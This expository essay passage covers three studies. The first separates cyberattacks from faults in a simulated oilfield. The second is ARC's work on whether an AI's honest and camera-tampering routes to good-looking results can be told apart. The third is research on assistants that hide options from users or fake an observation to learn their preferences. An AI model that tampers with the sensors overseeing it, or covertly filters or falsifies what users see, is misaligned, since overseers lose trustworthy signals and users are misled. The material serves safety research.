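The system detected every attack, and detected attacks fastest, but at first it usually gave the wrong cause. The alarm goes off after very little evidence, when an attack still looks much like a fault. Some cases never become clear, because the simulated attacks and faults both sometimes made a single instrument drift gradually, by amounts drawn from the same range. Aljumaily and colleagues point out that these cases are partly indistinguishable by construction, just as the guard's light looks the same whether an intruder tampered with it in the afternoon or a switch jammed.

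Attacks differ from faults mostly in their pattern. In the simulation, 85% of faults affect one instrument, while 70% of attacks affect several that share a network connection. Some attackers play back old readings along with their noise. Real noise never repeats exactly, so the classifier can look for the repetition. It correctly labelled about 95% of the clearly affected stretches of these attacks.

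An attacker who knows about these clues can avoid leaving them. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker who alters seven instruments together so that the readings still fit the model. This set off the alarm in 45% of episodes, compared with about 8% expected by chance, but the system attributed it to an attack in only 2%. The alarm probably went off that often only because the simulated attacker ignored the time wells take to warm up and cool down. All the figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how attackers behave, and nobody has tested the system on a real oilfield.

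An operator can make a good decision without knowing the cause. Aljumaily and colleagues assign illustrative costs to each action:

| Action | Cost if it is a fault | Cost if it is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Send a technician | 1 | 50 |
| Call the security team | 8 | 2 |
| Ask an analyst to investigate | 3 | 6 |

If a fault and an attack are the only possibilities, sending a technician has the lowest expected cost when the probability of an attack is below about 4%, calling the security team has the lowest when it is above about 56%, and asking the analyst has the lowest in between. In the simulation, always acting on the most probable cause had an average cost of 8.80 per episode, compared with 4.28 for calling the security team at every alarm. Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, with the analyst as an option, reduced the average to 3.18. Waiting six hours before choosing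 reduced it to 2.56, but that figure excludes any damage an attacker does during the wait.

Another approach is to keep a running estimate of which sensors are compromised. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes a system that updates the probability that each sensor is under attack, switches off sensors when that probability is high, and probes them when the estimate is uncertain. The guard's ten o'clock test was also a probe, but it failed because the intruder knew when to expect it.

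### Right answers from a broken method

Aljumaily and colleagues also tested their system, without adjusting it, at a second simulated site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments. There it labelled every alarm an attack, so its diagnosis at the moment of the alarm was correct for every attack, up from 42% at the first site, but wrong for every fault and weather effect. It also raised about eleven times as many false alarms as its designers intended.

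Refitting the digital twin to 60 normal episodes from the new site raised the system's overall score for naming causes from 0.15 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. But the share of attacks it named correctly at the time of the alarm fell from 100% to 45%. The earlier version had named every attack correctly only because it would have labeled any alarm an attack, so someone who tested both versions on attacks alone would have chosen the worse one.

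A program that sets out its reasoning can also be right by accident. Suppose one simplifies fractions by crossing out the numerator's last digit and the denominator's first digit whenever they match. It correctly turns 16/64 into 1/4, 19/95 into 1/5, 26/65 into 2/5 and 49/98 into 4/8. If its developers test it on these four fractions and check only the answers, it gets full marks. If they also reward those answers during training, they reinforce the trick.

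Reading the program's working would expose the trick only if the working accurately records how it got the answer. A program could cross out the sixes in 16/64, then print a valid explanation about dividing both numbers by 16 that played no part in its answer. A better test is to give it a different fraction, such as 15/54. The program will cross out the fives and answer 1/4, when the correct answer is 5/18.

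This test works because we already know how to simplify fractions and can pick one for which the trick fails. Such a test is harder to design if we don't know what the faulty method is or can't check the answer ourselves.

### Two ways to pass the same test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a system that predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan and chooses the plan with the best predicted pictures. A plan might produce pictures of smiling people because people are happy or because it alters the cameras. If altering the cameras is easier, the system may choose that plan, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone.

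The pictures are the same in both cases, so ARC proposes to look inside the predictor. It ordinarily predicts a coherent picture because the cameras are responding to a coherent scene, but it can also predict one because the plan produces a convincing fake. These seem to be different mechanisms, and ARC asks whether there is always an efficient way to tell such mechanisms apart.

Its analogy is the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number *n* passes if dividing *a*ⁿ by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*, where *a* is a smaller number chosen for the test. For example, 7 passes with *a* = 3 because 3⁷ is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. With *a* = 2, 15 fails because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8.

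Every prime passes, whichever *a* we pick. So do a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a coincidence about its factors:

- If *p* is a prime that does not divide *a*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*.
- For the primes 3, 11 and 17, the exponent *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16. All three of these divide 560.
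- So *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. (If one of the primes does divide *a*, both remainders are 0.)
- Since *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave the same remainder for all three primes, they also do so for 561.

A prime *n* also meets this condition, because its only prime factor is *n* itself and *n* − 1 divides *n* − 1. A pass therefore has two possible explanations, and repeating the test with other values of *a* will never show which is correct.

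False passes are rare, but a search can still find them. Between 2 and 1,000, there are 168 primes and one Carmichael number, so 168 of the 169 numbers that always pass the Fermat test are prime. But if someone searches that range for a multiple of 3 that is greater than 3 and always passes, the search can only return 561, because no prime qualifies. Similarly, plans that alter the cameras might be a tiny fraction of all the plans that lead to good pictures, but they could be most or all of the plans that also meet some other, difficult requirement.

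The problem has a solution for prime numbers. The Miller–Rabin test, one of two stronger tests that ARC describes, repeatedly halves the exponent and checks the remainder each time. With *a* = 2 and *n* = 561, the remainders for the exponents 560 and 280 are both 1, but the remainder for 140 is 67. So 67 × 67, or 4,489, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 cannot be prime.

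ARC knows of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no known efficient method can tell which one was responsible. But the post gives only about a 20% chance that such mechanisms can always be distinguished well enough to rule out sensor tampering. It would be very surprising if a claim about all possible mechanisms were true, and the failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence while nobody has precisely defined "distinct mechanisms". Primality testing is also a discouraging precedent, because people used Fermat's test long before anyone found stronger ones. Similarly, a system might learn to predict pictures without anyone having a method for learning what separates real ones from fakes.

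If the two mechanisms can't be told apart, the predictor itself may be unable to represent whether people are happy or the cameras are compromised. ARC admits that accusing the system of hiding what it knows would then be odd, but the harm to people would be the same.

One alternative is to harden the sensors until doing the task is easier than tampering with them. The post suggests using many redundant sensors and having people look for ways to defeat them. But redundancy doesn't help in the three-thermometer example if a "reading" is just whatever ends up in a database, because somebody who controls the database can shift all three readings at once. Another idea is to make tampering hard enough that no plan would do it by accident. The hope is that a system that has to tamper deliberately must contain something that distinguishes tampering from doing the task, and that people could detect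 it.

### An assistant that hides information to help

Someone can interfere with an observation without being an adversary. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study an AI assistant that has exactly the same goals as its user, when each may see things the other can't. They count an action as interfering with the user's observations if the assistant could have given the user more information through another action with the same effects on the world.

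In one example, a user asks a computer which of ten versions of a program are available to install. Suppose five are available, and only two of those work with the user's other software. An assistant can see which ones work but can't tell the user. It can, though, remove versions from the list before the user sees it. A user who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the three that don't work, the user always succeeds.

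Removing a version counts as interference because the assistant could have left the list alone. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some situations, including this one, every optimal way for the user and assistant to act involves such interference. The assistant doesn't need to interfere if it has no private information or can send the user unlimited messages. In practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

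Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because the user can still have accurate beliefs. If the user knows that the assistant removes whatever won't work, the short list is more informative than the full one because it shows which versions are compatible. They therefore define a second kind of interference that, like Ward's definition of deception, applies to the assistant's whole policy. A policy interferes only if another policy with the same effects would have given the user more information, assuming the user knows which policy the assistant is following. They prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference in this sense.

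This defence depends on the user knowing the policy. A user who takes the short list at face value will falsely believe that only two versions are available, and will choose a working version partly because of that belief. The plan also succeeds with this user, so its success doesn't show that the user knew the policy.

An assistant may also have reason to interfere when the user makes mistakes. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that identifies only the better setting, which the user then expects to be worth 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which people choose the better option more reliably when the difference in value is larger. With one natural parameter value, users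 choose correctly 98% of the time after reading the summary. After reading the manual, they do so 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The less informative summary therefore gives a slightly higher average value, 3.93 compared with 3.86 for the manual.

Hiding information can also do harm, which Emmons and colleagues measured in a simulation. A simulated user chose one of five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. The user saw the first number for every product. The assistant saw the second number for some of them and could hide products from the user. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products and so making the choice itself. When the user chose more sensibly, hiding too many products wasted what the user knew. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any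 product only did harm.

Their most troubling example involves a false observation. A user is choosing between two computers, both designed for ordinary processing, and the assistant makes one look as if it were designed for graphics. It does this to learn which type the user prefers, so that it can choose correctly for the user later. By the loosest of Firozabadi and colleagues' definitions, this is deception if the assistant is trying to make the user believe that a graphics computer is on offer. But the assistant may not need the user to believe this. A user who strongly prefers graphics computers, and knows that the offer is sometimes fake, will still choose that computer in case the offer is real, and the assistant will learn the user's preference.
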